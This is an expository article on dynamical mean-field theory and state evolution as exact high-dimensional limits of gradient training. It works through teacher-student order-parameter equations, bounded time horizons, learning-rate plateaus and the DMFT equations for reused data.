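# Dynamical mean-field theory and state evolution for high-dimensional gradient training, and why their predictions hold only over bounded times

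## What do these theories try to predict, and what counts as a long training run?

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) and state evolution are related mathematical methods for predicting how a model changes as a gradient-based algorithm trains it on data with very many input features. They predict how quantities such as the error on new data, or the similarity between the model's weights and the rule behind the labels, change over training time. DMFT began in the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms interact at random. State evolution began with approximate message passing, a family of iterative algorithms whose behaviour in high dimensions is unusually simple, and many proofs of DMFT now use it.

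Both theories describe a large system by summary quantities, as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, attribute the appeal of physics for learning theory to this search for large-scale regularities in systems with many interacting parts. The predictions become exact only as the number of features, d, goes to infinity. But the work of computing them does not grow with d, as *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out for DMFT, so a laptop can solve equations that describe a model with a million weights.

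### Teacher and student

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate η, also called the step size, sets that distance. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch, so each step takes little computation but is noisy.

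Much of the theory concerns a two-layer network. Its input x is a list of d numbers. Each of its K hidden units has a weight vector wₖ, also of length d, with which it forms the weighted sum wₖ·x/√d. The unit then applies a nonlinear function g, and the network adds up the results using a second, much smaller set of weights vₖ:

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ g(wₖ·x/√d)

Dividing by √d keeps the weighted sum at about the same size regardless of the number of features. In the basic theory, K stays fixed (at four, for example) as d grows.

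Exact predictions about training also require an exact description of the data. The standard choice is the teacher-student model, in which a network with fixed weights, the teacher, produces the labels, and the network being trained, the student, is trained to match it. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) uses inputs whose d features are independent standard Gaussians. The teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors uₘ, and the label is its output plus random noise. A teacher with one hidden direction is called a single-index model, and one with a few is called a multi-index model. The error of interest is half the squared difference between the student and teacher outputs, averaged over all possible inputs.

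This set-up is artificial, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent and nobody knows the function that labels photographs. But it lets the theorist know the right answer and measure the student's distance from it at every moment. Some of the assumptions can also be relaxed. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2026), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, prove that their limit is the same for a wide class of independent, light-tailed features, Gaussian or not. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, allow clustered inputs. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) still uses the teacher, Gaussian inputs and a fresh example at each step, but lets the width grow with d.

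### Why a few averages have a limit

If the d coordinates of a vector x are independent standard Gaussians, each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2. Their average, ‖x‖²/d, therefore has mean 1 and variance 2/d. Its typical deviation from 1 is √(2/d), which is about 0.14 at d = 100, 0.014 at d = 10,000 and 0.0014 at d = 1,000,000. Probabilists call this concentration. A single coordinate still varies by about 1 from draw to draw, however large d is. The coordinates need not be Gaussian. *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025) presents a theorem from Roman Vershynin's textbook on high-dimensional probability, under which the length of any vector with independent, light-tailed, unit-variance coordinates differs from √d by an amount that does not grow with d.

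Like the single coordinate, the student's full list of weights differs between runs with different random seeds, and a larger d does not bring the lists together. The lists also have no fixed vector to approach, because each hidden unit has 1,000 weights at d = 1,000 and 10,000 at d = 10,000. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) starts from the observation that the full trajectory of SGD can have no high-dimensional limit because the space it moves in keeps growing, but the trajectory of a few summary statistics can.

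For the two-layer student those statistics, the order parameters, are mostly inner products divided by d:

- Rₖₘ = wₖ·uₘ/d, the overlap between student unit k and teacher unit m
- Qₖₗ = wₖ·wₗ/d, the overlap between two student units, or the squared length of one of them when k = l

Each order parameter is an average over d coordinates, so it can concentrate. Together, the order parameters also determine the error. For a fresh Gaussian input, the weighted sums inside the student and the teacher are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the entries of R and Q and the teacher's own overlaps, which never change. The error therefore depends on the individual weights only through these numbers. Goldt and colleagues give an example with d = 784, the pixel count of a 28-by-28 image, and four hidden units each in teacher and student. The student's first layer has 3,136 weights, which are replaced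 by 26 order parameters (16 overlaps with the teacher and 10 among the student's own units). The error curve computed from the order parameters agreed very well with a single run of SGD.

The example of ‖x‖²/d is easy because the coordinates of x are independent. After one training step, the weights depend on the data and their coordinates are no longer independent, so the theorems have to show that the averages still concentrate at every step. The fraction of weights between 0.5 and 1 is also an average over d coordinates, so when such averages concentrate, the whole histogram of the weights can have a limit, even though the list of individual weights cannot. DMFT uses this by following the random path of one typical weight.

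### Fresh data and reused data

How hard it is to prove concentration depends on how the algorithm uses its data. Online (one-pass) SGD uses a new example at each step and then discards it, so the number of steps equals the number of examples seen, as Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) point out in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*. Because each example is new, the current weights are independent of it, which is why a few ordinary differential equations are enough to describe online training. Online training also avoids overfitting, because the model never trains on the same example twice and so cannot memorise it.

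Practitioners usually go through a training set of n examples many times. Multi-pass SGD does this in batches, so the weights already depend on each example when it is used again. Theories differ in the batch size they allow. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) requires each batch to be a fixed fraction of the data set, which is much larger than the batches used in practice. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) covers batches that make up a vanishing fraction of the data set, down to a single example.

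Full-batch gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, so the only randomness is in the data and the starting weights. Celentano and colleagues study this case, mainly in its continuous-time form, gradient flow.

For reused data the usual setting is the proportional limit, in which n and d go to infinity together while their ratio δ = n/d stays fixed. Celentano and colleagues explain that with far fewer examples than features, gradient flow quickly fits the training set perfectly for most reasonable losses, and with far more, it behaves as though it were trained on the entire population. The interesting case lies between these extremes, where fitting the sample and learning the underlying rule have comparable effects. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-dimensional limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, recover the equations of online SGD from this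 setting by letting δ go to infinity, since a small batch from a huge data set almost never contains an example that the algorithm has already used.

### What one unit of time means

A limit theorem needs a clock on which something visible happens while d grows. For online SGD, a single update shows what that clock must be. With learning rate η, a step on the example x moves wₖ by

−(η/√d) · (f(x) − y) · vₖ g′(wₖ·x/√d) · x

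Taking the inner product of the weight update with uₘ and dividing by d gives the change in the overlap Rₖₘ, which is η/d times a product of quantities of order 1. One example therefore changes the overlap by about 1/d, and it takes about d examples to change it noticeably. The macroscopic time t for online SGD is the number of steps divided by d. At d = 10,000 and η = 1, t = 10 means 100,000 steps, each on a new sample.

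Papers also differ in how they define time. Goldt and colleagues, and Mignacco and Mori, use steps divided by d and leave the learning rate in the equations. Nishiyama and Imaizumi multiply by the learning rate, so with η = 0.2 and d = 10,000, reaching t = 10 takes 500,000 steps. Arnaboldi and colleagues also divide by the width, so with four hidden units and η = 1, it takes 400,000 steps. These factors only rescale the time axis if the learning rate and the width stay fixed. If the learning rate instead shrinks as η = 1/√d, reaching t = 10 under a definition that includes η takes 10·d·√d samples, or 10 million at d = 10,000. Under the definition without η, the same run lasts until t = 10√d, which grows without bound as d increases.

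For full-batch descent, t is the number of iterations times the step size. It is not divided by d because each iteration already uses a number of examples proportional to d. With step size 0.1, t = 10 is 100 iterations. If d = 10,000 and n = 20,000, those iterations compute 2 million per-example gradients but use only 20,000 distinct examples. Fan and Wang count time in epochs, or passes through the training set. With the same n and a batch size of one, ten epochs are 200,000 steps. The numbers of steps, gradients and distinct examples are equal in online SGD but differ otherwise.

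### Bounded time

A bounded time horizon is a final time T that stays fixed as d goes to infinity. The theorem of Goldt and colleagues has the typical form. At every step up to d·T, the expected gap between the actual and predicted order parameters is at most C(T)/√d, where C(T) depends on T but not on d, so for any fixed T the error vanishes as d grows. Celentano and colleagues also stress that they take the limit at fixed times. Han (2025), in *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent*, describes the DMFT results for gradient descent as valid when the number of iterations stays bounded or grows very slowly with the dimension, and calls this a major limitation.

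The table compares a bounded horizon, T = 10, with three that grow with d. The logarithm is natural, and the numbers in brackets are how many samples online SGD uses by each horizon at unit learning rate.

| Time t | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 | Within a bounded horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 10 (10,000) | 10 (100,000) | 10 (10 million) | Yes |
| log d | 6.9 (6,900) | 9.2 (92,000) | 13.8 (13.8 million) | No |
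| √d | 32 (32,000) | 100 (1 million) | 1,000 (1 billion) | No |
| d | 1,000 (1 million) | 10,000 (100 million) | 1,000,000 (1 trillion) | No |

A run's length in this sense depends on the number of steps relative to d, so a run with many steps can still be short. A run of 100,000 online samples reaches t = 1,000 if d is 100, t = 10 if d is 10,000, and t = 0.1 if d is a million.

A training time of log d lies outside every bounded horizon, because log d eventually exceeds any fixed T. But it grows so slowly that it does not pass 10 until d reaches about 22,000, or 20 until d reaches about 485 million. A single run has only one value of d, so it cannot by itself be classified as inside or outside a bounded horizon. The distinction applies to a rule for how training time grows with d. It matters because some events follow such a rule. Celentano and colleagues note that in certain problems gradient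 methods learn nothing substantial until a time of order log d.

A bounded horizon can be long. T can be 1,000 as well as 10, though the prediction may become accurate only at a far larger d. At modest times, the limit can predict training well at ordinary problem sizes. Nishiyama and Imaizumi trained a logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, by multi-pass SGD with d = 1,024 and n = 2,048. Their DMFT curves matched the average training and test errors of ten runs well at several learning rates, even though the labels in this experiment fell outside the conditions of their theorem.

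The theorems fix T and let d go to infinity, but an actual run has a finite d and may continue as long as its error keeps falling. When does a prediction for fixed T describe a long run at finite d?

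## How does online training reduce to a few differential equations?

The differential equations for online SGD follow from the update that a single example causes. Here the two-layer student and teacher have K and M hidden units, and every second-layer weight is fixed at 1 so that only the student's first layer learns. Physicists call this network a soft committee machine. Time t is the number of examples seen divided by d.

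### From one update to the equations

For an input x, let λₖ = wₖ·x/√d be the weighted sum inside student unit k, and let ρₘ = uₘ·x/√d be the weighted sum inside teacher unit m. These numbers are the pre-activations, which the units pass through the function g. The student's mistake on the example is Δ = f(x) − y, where the label y includes the noise. The SGD step is

wₖ → wₖ − (η/√d) Δ g′(λₖ) x

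The corresponding update of the overlap with teacher unit m is

Rₖₘ → Rₖₘ − (η/d) Δ g′(λₖ) ρₘ

The overlap Qₖₗ = wₖ·wₗ/d is a product of two vectors that both move, so its update has an extra term:

Qₖₗ → Qₖₗ − (η/d) [Δ g′(λₖ) λₗ + Δ g′(λₗ) λₖ] + (η²/d) Δ² g′(λₖ) g′(λₗ) · ‖x‖²/d

The η² term is as large as the others here, though it would be negligible in a low-dimensional problem with a small step. Each step changes each weight only slightly, but all d coordinates contribute to its squared length, and ‖x‖²/d is close to 1. The term describes the noise that SGD adds to the weights by learning from one example at a time.

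One example changes an overlap by an unpredictable amount of order 1/d, but many examples together have a predictable effect. At d = 10,000, an interval of 0.1 in t contains 1,000 examples. Their average effect on an overlap is of order 0.1, while their random deviations from the average largely cancel and add up to about √1,000/10,000, or 0.003. As d grows, the random part vanishes and the overlaps follow

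dRₖₘ/dt = −η ⟨Δ g′(λₖ) ρₘ⟩

dQₖₗ/dt = −η ⟨Δ g′(λₖ) λₗ⟩ − η ⟨Δ g′(λₗ) λₖ⟩ + η² ⟨Δ² g′(λₖ) g′(λₗ)⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over a fresh example and its label noise.

The input x enters these averages only through the K + M pre-activations. As before, these are jointly Gaussian, because each is a weighted sum of the same d Gaussian features, with weights that do not depend on x. They have mean zero, and their covariances are

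⟨λₖλₗ⟩ = Qₖₗ, ⟨λₖρₘ⟩ = Rₖₘ, ⟨ρₘρₙ⟩ = uₘ·uₙ/d = Pₘₙ

With P fixed, every average on the right-hand side is a function of Q and R, so the system is closed and can be solved without information about individual weights. Mignacco and Mori point out that Gaussian features are not essential, because the central limit theorem makes a sum over many features nearly Gaussian. The assumption of fresh examples is harder to drop, because the pre-activations no longer have this simple distribution when the algorithm reuses data.

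The equations date from 1995. Biehl and Schwarze introduced the approach, and Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, applied it to students and teachers with any number of hidden units.

### The error as a function of the overlaps

The generalisation error ε, half the mean squared difference from the teacher's noiseless output, is also an average over the pre-activations. For most functions g a computer has to evaluate it numerically. Saad and Solla chose g(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, for which it has a closed form:

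ε = (1/π) [ Σₖₗ arcsin( Qₖₗ / √((1 + Qₖₖ)(1 + Qₗₗ)) ) + Σₘₙ arcsin( Pₘₙ / √((1 + Pₘₘ)(1 + Pₙₙ)) ) − 2 Σₖₘ arcsin( Rₖₘ / √((1 + Qₖₖ)(1 + Pₘₘ)) ) ]

With one student unit and one teacher unit, and Q = P = 1, this reduces to ε = 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2). The error is 0.333 when the student has no overlap with the teacher (R = 0), 0.172 at R = 0.5, and zero at R = 1.

The averages in the differential equations have closed forms for this g too, which Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, write out. For one student unit and one teacher unit with P = 1, their formula gives

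dR/dt = (2η/π) · 1/(1 + Q) · [ (1 + Q − R²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − R/√(1 + 2Q) ]

At Q = 1 and R = 0, the right-hand side is η/π, so the overlap starts growing immediately. At Q = R = 1, the two terms in the brackets cancel, and the student stays at the solution if the labels are noiseless.

### Linear regression in full

If g(z) = z and there is one hidden unit on each side, the network is an ordinary linear regression and the equations are solvable by hand. Let the label noise have variance s. Here it is convenient to follow the whole squared error, without the factor of one half:

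e = ⟨(λ − ρ)²⟩ = Q − 2R + P

Since g′ = 1 and Δ = λ − ρ − noise, the two equations become

dR/dt = −η(R − P)

dQ/dt = −2η(Q − R) + η²(e + s)

Subtracting twice the first from the second leaves an equation in e alone, de/dt = −2ηe + η²(e + s). Dividing by η, which amounts to measuring time as τ = ηt, gives

de/dτ = −2e + η(e + s)

The term −2e is the progress that gradient descent would make on the average loss. The term η(e + s) is the noise from single examples. It has two sources: the label noise s and the student's own error e, which makes each example pull the weights in a somewhat wrong direction. As e falls, progress slows, but the contribution of s stays the same, so the error settles where the two terms balance:

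e* = ηs/(2 − η)

The solution is e(τ) = e* + (e(0) − e*) exp(−(2 − η)τ). For η = 0.5, s = 0.1 and e(0) = 1, the error is 0.249 at τ = 1, 0.081 at τ = 2 and 0.036 at τ = 4, and it approaches e* = 0.033. At d = 10,000, τ = 4 corresponds to 80,000 examples.

The exponent changes sign at η = 2. At exactly that rate the error grows steadily, and above it exponentially. Below it the error converges, though not always to a useful value:

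| Learning rate η | Final error e* (s = 0.1) | Examples for the distance to e* to fall tenfold (d = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 121,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 31,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 23,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 31,000 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 121,000 |
| 2 or more | none | never |

Training converges as fast at a learning rate of 1.5 as at 0.5 but ends with nine times the error. At 1.9, the student ends with a higher error than it started with. Goldt and colleagues derived the same plateau for linear students in their version of the theory, and it matched a single run of SGD. Their result also covers K hidden units with second-layer weights of 1. Each unit then receives the same update, so the combined weight vector moves K times as far, and training diverges at η = 2/K.

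*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) gives an exact step-by-step recursion for the expected error of online SGD in linear models of any size. When all features have the same variance, the recursion differs from the limiting equation only in using discrete steps and replacing η(e + s) with η((1 + 2/d)e + s). At d = 100, the critical learning rate is 1.96 instead of 2, and the final error after a very long run with η = 0.5 and s = 0.1 is 0.0336 instead of 0.0333. Both differences shrink as 1/d.

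So the prediction for the expected error stays accurate however long training lasts, because the dynamics contract. Two solutions that start a distance g apart are g·exp(−(2 − η)τ) apart at time τ. If finite-d effects push the error away from the prediction by at most a small amount b per unit of τ, the accumulated deviation never exceeds b/(2 − η). The dynamics of a non-linear network need not contract, and in the next example small differences grow.

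### Hidden units that specialise

Saad and Solla integrated the equations for three student units learning from three teacher units, with noiseless labels and η = 0.1. The teacher's weight vectors were orthogonal and of unit length. They drew the initial overlaps between student and teacher from the range 0 to 10⁻¹², so the student started with almost no preference among the teacher units.

The error first fell quickly and then stopped at a plateau, where every student unit had roughly the same overlap with every teacher unit. The student was approximating the sum of three different units with three nearly interchangeable ones. For small learning rates, the equations give a plateau overlap of R = 1/√(K(2K − 1)), which is 0.26 for K = 3, with an error of 0.0203. This state is an unstable fixed point. A student with perfectly equal overlaps would stay there for ever, but if one overlap is slightly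 larger than the others, the difference grows until each student unit matches one teacher unit and loses its overlap with the rest. Saad and Solla call this specialisation. The error then falls exponentially to zero.

Their small-η analysis also gives the speed of the escape. When K = 3, the difference grows by a factor of e every 21.7/η units of t, or every 217 units at η = 0.1. At that η, each tenfold reduction in the initial difference therefore lengthens the plateau by about 500 units. The equations predict specialisation only if the initial difference is nonzero, however small. Random initial weights give overlaps of order 1/√d, so the length of the plateau also depends on d.

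A larger learning rate shortens the plateau, but the rate has an upper limit, as in linear regression. According to the analysis that Goldt and colleagues report, the zero-error solution for K student and K teacher units is stable only up to η = √3π/(K + 3/√5 − 1), which is about 1.63 for K = 3.

With noisy labels the student does not reach zero error, and Goldt and colleagues used the equations to ask how the remaining error depends on the student's size. For a small learning rate and K ≥ M, it is

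ε* ≈ (ηs/2π) · (K − M + M/√3)

The surplus K − M units have no teacher unit to match, so they pick up label noise instead. With two teacher units, going from two to five student units multiplies the final error by about 3.6. If SGD also trains the second layer, extra S-shaped units lower the final error instead, because several student units share one teacher unit and their errors partly average out. With a single teacher unit, the final error falls as 1/K.

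### The theorem behind the equations

Physicists derived the equations heuristically in the 1990s, and Goldt and colleagues later proved them for two-layer students, with the error bound C(T)/√d for runs up to a fixed time T. The proof bounds two sources of error. First, the average change in the order parameters at each step equals 1/d times the right-hand side of the differential equations, up to an error of order d^(−3/2). Over d·T steps these errors add up to order 1/√d. Second, the random part of each step has variance of order 1/d². As in the earlier argument about cancelling fluctuations, random parts from different steps partly cancel, so their sum over d·T steps also has order 1/√d. The proof then uses an auxiliary process to compare the noisy overlaps with the smooth solution. The constant C(T) accounts for how much the dynamics amplify small early deviations, and it may increase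 with T.

The theorem requires g and its first two derivatives to be bounded. The erf function meets this condition, but linear units and the ReLU, max(z, 0), do not. Goldt and colleagues also simulated linear and ReLU networks, which the theorem therefore doesn't cover.

*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) covers linear and logistic regression, among other models, and allows features to be correlated and have different variances. Two overlaps are then not enough, because the student learns faster along high-variance directions. The paper instead tracks a small matrix of overlaps for each of the d principal directions of the data. This gives a deterministic system with a number of equations proportional to d, which a computer can still solve efficiently. Its solution matches SGD up to any fixed time with a probability that approaches 1 quickly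 as d grows.

### When do summary statistics close?

Ben Arous and colleagues gave conditions under which a set of summary statistics has such a limit. Their theorem covers general losses and does not assume a teacher network. The main condition is that the statistics be asymptotically closable, meaning that as d grows, the expected change in each statistic during the next step depends on the current weights only through the statistics themselves. This expected change includes the second-order effect of gradient noise. A similar condition applies to the size of the random fluctuations. Under some further regularity conditions, the statistics then converge over any fixed time interval to the solution of a differential equation, which may contain a random term.

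The expected change has two parts, a drift and a corrector. The drift is the change that gradient descent on the population loss would cause. The corrector is the average effect of gradient noise on statistics that are nonlinear in the weights, such as a squared length. In the linear regression, the drift is −2e and the corrector is η(e + s).

The corrector depends on how the step size shrinks as d grows. When the weights have length of order 1, a step size of c/d, with c constant, makes the corrector as large as the drift in all their examples. They call this step size critical, and the constant learning rate η in the earlier equations corresponds to it. If the step size shrinks faster than 1/d, the corrector vanishes and the statistics follow gradient descent on the population loss. If it shrinks more slowly, the limit may not exist. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural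 networks* instead studies a regime where the noise contribution vanishes.

The critical step size can change what training is able to find. In one of their examples, every data point is a matrix λvvᵀ + noise, where v is an unknown unit vector, and SGD tries to recover v from a stream of such matrices. Two statistics are enough: the overlap m with v, and the squared length r² of the part of the weights orthogonal to v. With step size c/d they obey

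dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²)

dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c)

The noise holds r² at c. A non-zero overlap must then satisfy m² = λ − c, so the signal strength λ must exceed c. With λ = 1.2, the overlap reaches 0.45 at c = 1 and 0.84 at c = 0.5. With λ = 0.8 and c = 1, SGD recovers none of the signal in the limit. If the step size shrinks faster than 1/d, the threshold disappears.

In the examples of Ben Arous and colleagues, the random term is zero for the usual statistics, and they call this limit ballistic. Near a fixed point of the differential equation, the statistics move too little for the change to appear on this scale. Magnifying them by √d reveals random motion, which a second application of the theorem describes.

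Some models don't reduce to a finite list of closed equations. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two trained weights, or a difference of their squares. Tracking the relevant state of the weights requires a partial differential equation. For any ε below 1/2, its predictions are within C·d^(−ε) of SGD up to a fixed time, again with high probability.

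### Random starts that fail on the XOR task

Even when the limit is deterministic, runs that start from different random weights can reach different solutions. Ben Arous and colleagues show this with a classification task based on XOR, the "one or the other but not both" function, which a single-layer network cannot represent. Inputs of the first class cluster around μ and −μ, and those of the second around ν and −ν, where μ and ν are orthogonal vectors. The network has four hidden ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers with a small penalty on large weights.

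The state of this network consists of 22 statistics: the four second-layer weights, four overlaps of the hidden weight vectors with μ, four with ν, and ten overlaps among the parts of those vectors orthogonal to both. When the noise in the inputs is small, the limiting equations have 39 connected sets of fixed points, of which 24 are single stable points. At each stable point, a different hidden unit responds to each of the four clusters.

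From random Gaussian weights, the network reaches such a point with probability only 3/32 and otherwise settles at a poor classifier. This probability follows from the signs of the initial weights. A unit with a positive second-layer weight moves towards μ or −μ, depending on the sign of its initial overlap with μ. A unit with a negative weight moves towards ν or −ν in the same way. Each unit therefore belongs to one of four equally likely types, and the network needs all four. Its four units cover all the types in 24 of 256 equally likely assignments, which is 3/32. In simulations with 500 features, 500 runs of 100 steps per feature produced good and bad classifiers in the predicted proportions.

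Wider networks fail less often. The general formula that Ben Arous and colleagues give is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K

This gives 9% for four units, 62% for eight and 96% for sixteen. They describe the result as a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks succeed because they contain more small subnetworks that might have good initial weights.

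The fixed points where the failed runs settle are unstable, so the failure may not be permanent. In a simpler two-cluster task with the same problem, Ben Arous and colleagues note that escape is impossible without input noise. With noise, escape takes much longer than the order-d number of steps that the limiting equations cover.

### Finding the best training schedule

Researchers now also use the equations to design training. In the linear regression example, the error follows de/dt = −2ηe + η²(e + s) in time t, and the learning rate that makes it fall fastest at each moment is η = e/(e + s). With s = 0.1 and e(0) = 1, this rate starts at 0.91 and decreases as the error shrinks. Late in training the error is close to s/t, so it does not plateau. At t = 20 this schedule gives an error of 0.0066. The best constant rate for a run of that length, about 0.17, gives 0.0113, and η = 0.5 gives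 0.033.

Choosing the best learning rate at each moment is optimal here only because the state is a single number. With more than one order parameter, a choice that reduces the error now may slow learning later. In the 1990s, researchers worked out optimal learning-rate schedules for two-layer networks by optimising over the whole run. Mignacco and Mori extend this idea to other choices, such as the order of easy and hard examples, the fraction of units that dropout switches off, and the noise level in training a denoising network. They apply optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, to the order-parameter equations. Applying it to all the weights would usually be infeasible.

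Bordelon and Mori study learning-rate schedules for a linear model whose feature variances decrease as a power law, as they often do in natural data. The best schedule depends on the planned length of the run, L. If the target is easy relative to the features, the rate decays throughout training. If the target is hard, the rate stays at its largest stable value for most of the run and decays only in a final fraction that shrinks as L grows. In one easy case, the error above its minimum falls as L^(−0.71), compared with L^(−0.56) for the best constant rate. In one hard case, the exponents are −0.5 and −0.33, respectively. The paper's recursion for the expected error is exact at every step, so these long-run results do not require a bounded training time.

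Real networks showed both patterns. The best starting learning rate for image classifiers stayed the same for longer runs, provided that the rate decayed enough at the end, which matches the hard case. For small language models, the best starting rate changed with the length of the run even with decay, as in the easy case.

*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) applies the method to learning with expensive labels. A linear classifier receives a stream of unlabelled examples, and an expert can label some of them for a fee. The state consists of two numbers, the overlap m between the classifier's weight vector and the true direction, and the weight vector's squared length q. The error rate is (1/π) arccos(m/√q).

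With a fixed budget of labels, the best policy found requests labels for examples whose distance from the decision boundary lies between two thresholds that change over time. It reaches a lower final error than random selection, choosing only the examples nearest the boundary, or a greedy policy that minimises the error at each step. The optimisation problem is non-convex, so a better policy may exist. For runs up to t = 20, single simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the predicted final errors.

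## What changes when the same data are used again?

The online equations hold only while each weight update uses new examples. A second pass through the data breaks this condition, and the effect can be seen in a single training step.

### One example's effect on its own prediction

Take a linear student, whose prediction on a training example x is r = w·x/√d, and let Δ be its error there. An SGD step on this example changes the weights by −(η/√d)Δx, which changes the prediction on the same example by

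−ηΔ · ‖x‖²/d ≈ −ηΔ

At η = 0.5, the step halves the error Δ on this example, however large d is. It changes the prediction on a different example x′ by −ηΔ·(x·x′)/d. The factor x·x′/d has a random sign and a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.01 at d = 10,000, so the prediction on x′ typically changes by about half a percent of Δ.

In online training the large change has no consequences, because the example is never used again. In multi-pass training the example is used again after about n steps, and by then steps on the other examples have reversed only part of the change. With n = 2d and η = 0.5, about 45% of the change remains after one epoch, according to the theory described below. The error is therefore smaller on an old example than on a new one, and this difference does not shrink as d grows.

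Reusing data breaks two parts of the online derivation. First, the predictions on training examples no longer follow the Gaussian distribution that Q and R determine. If they did, the error on the training set would equal the error on new data, and no model would overfit. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, give this as a reason to go beyond online training. Second, the current overlaps no longer determine how the overlaps will change next, because the remaining effect of an earlier step depends on when the algorithm took it and how large the error was then.

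Gerbelot and colleagues isolate the effect of reuse by first studying an artificial kind of full-batch gradient descent, which receives an entirely new data set at every step. In the high-dimensional limit, a typical weight θ then follows

θ(t+1) = (1 − γδ E[f″(z)]) θ(t) + γ · (new Gaussian noise)

Here γ is the step size, f is the loss on one example as a function of the prediction, and z is a Gaussian variable with the same mean square as θ(t). The next value depends only on the current value. In a simulation with d = 100 and 50 examples per step, a single run already matched the theory almost perfectly. When the algorithm reuses the same data set instead, the equation also includes sums over all earlier steps.

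### The equations of dynamical mean-field theory

Physicists had met the same difficulty in spin glasses. Each atom in these materials has a spin, a small magnetic moment, and the spins interact through random couplings that stay fixed over time. When one spin changes, it disturbs the others, and their reaction affects it later. Fan and Wang trace DMFT to 1981 and 1982 papers by Sompolinsky and Zippelius, which describe such a system through a single typical spin that feels a random force and a delayed reaction to its own past. In 1993 Crisanti, Horner and Sommers, and separately Cugliandolo and Kurchan, studied a model in which this description reduces to closed equations for two functions of two times. Cugliandolo and Kurchan used these equations to explain ageing, in which a system responds more slowly the longer it has been running. In machine learning, the weights correspond to the spins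 and the fixed data set to the random couplings.

The simplest case is gradient flow on a generalised linear model, whose output depends on a single weighted sum of the features. For one training example, let r be the student's weighted sum, r* the teacher's, and z the label noise. The function ℓ(r, r*, z) is the derivative of the loss with respect to r, which for the squared error is r − r* − z. The function h is the derivative of any penalty on large weights. Gradient flow then moves weight number j according to

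dwⱼ/dt = −h(wⱼ) − (1/δ) Σᵢ ℓᵢ xᵢⱼ/√d

where the sum runs over the n training examples and δ = n/d. DMFT replaces the d weights by one random path θ(t), and the n training predictions by one random path r(t). In the form that Nishiyama and Imaizumi use, without the noise of mini-batches, the two paths obey

dθ/dt = −h(θ(t)) − Γ(t) θ(t) − ∫₀ᵗ G_ℓ(t,s) θ(s) ds − G*(t) θ* + ξ(t)

r(t) = ω(t) − (1/δ) ∫₀ᵗ G_θ(t,s) ℓ(s) ds

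Here θ* is the teacher's weight for the same feature, and ℓ(s) is short for ℓ(r(s), r*, z). The paths ξ(t) and ω(t) are Gaussian processes, random paths whose values at any set of times are jointly Gaussian. The remaining symbols are averages over the two paths themselves:

- C_θ(t,s) = E[θ(t)θ(s)], the correlation function of the weights, which is also the covariance of ω(t) and ω(s)
- C_ℓ(t,s) = E[ℓ(t)ℓ(s)], the correlation function of the loss derivatives, which divided by δ is the covariance of ξ(t) and ξ(s)
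- G_θ(t,s) = E[∂θ(t)/∂ξ(s)], the response of a weight at time t to a small push at time s
- G_ℓ(t,s) = E[∂ℓ(t)/∂ω(s)], the response of a loss derivative at time t to a small change in the prediction at time s
- Γ(t) = E[∂ℓ/∂r], the average curvature of the loss at time t
- G*(t) = E[∂ℓ(t)/∂r*], the response of a loss derivative to a change in the teacher's prediction

Papers usually write R for the response functions, but here R already denotes an overlap. The overlaps are part of the solution, since Q at time t is C_θ(t,t) and R is E[θ(t)θ*]. ω(t) and r* are jointly Gaussian with covariance R.

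The second equation generalises the calculation for one example. Its first term, ω(t), has the distribution of the prediction on an example not used in training. The integral adds up a training example's influence on its own prediction. At each earlier time s, the example moved the weights by an amount proportional to ℓ(s), and G_θ(t,s) is the fraction of that movement remaining at time t. This split also gives the gap between training and test error, because the test error is an average over ω(t) and r*, and the training error is the same average with r(t) in place of ω(t).

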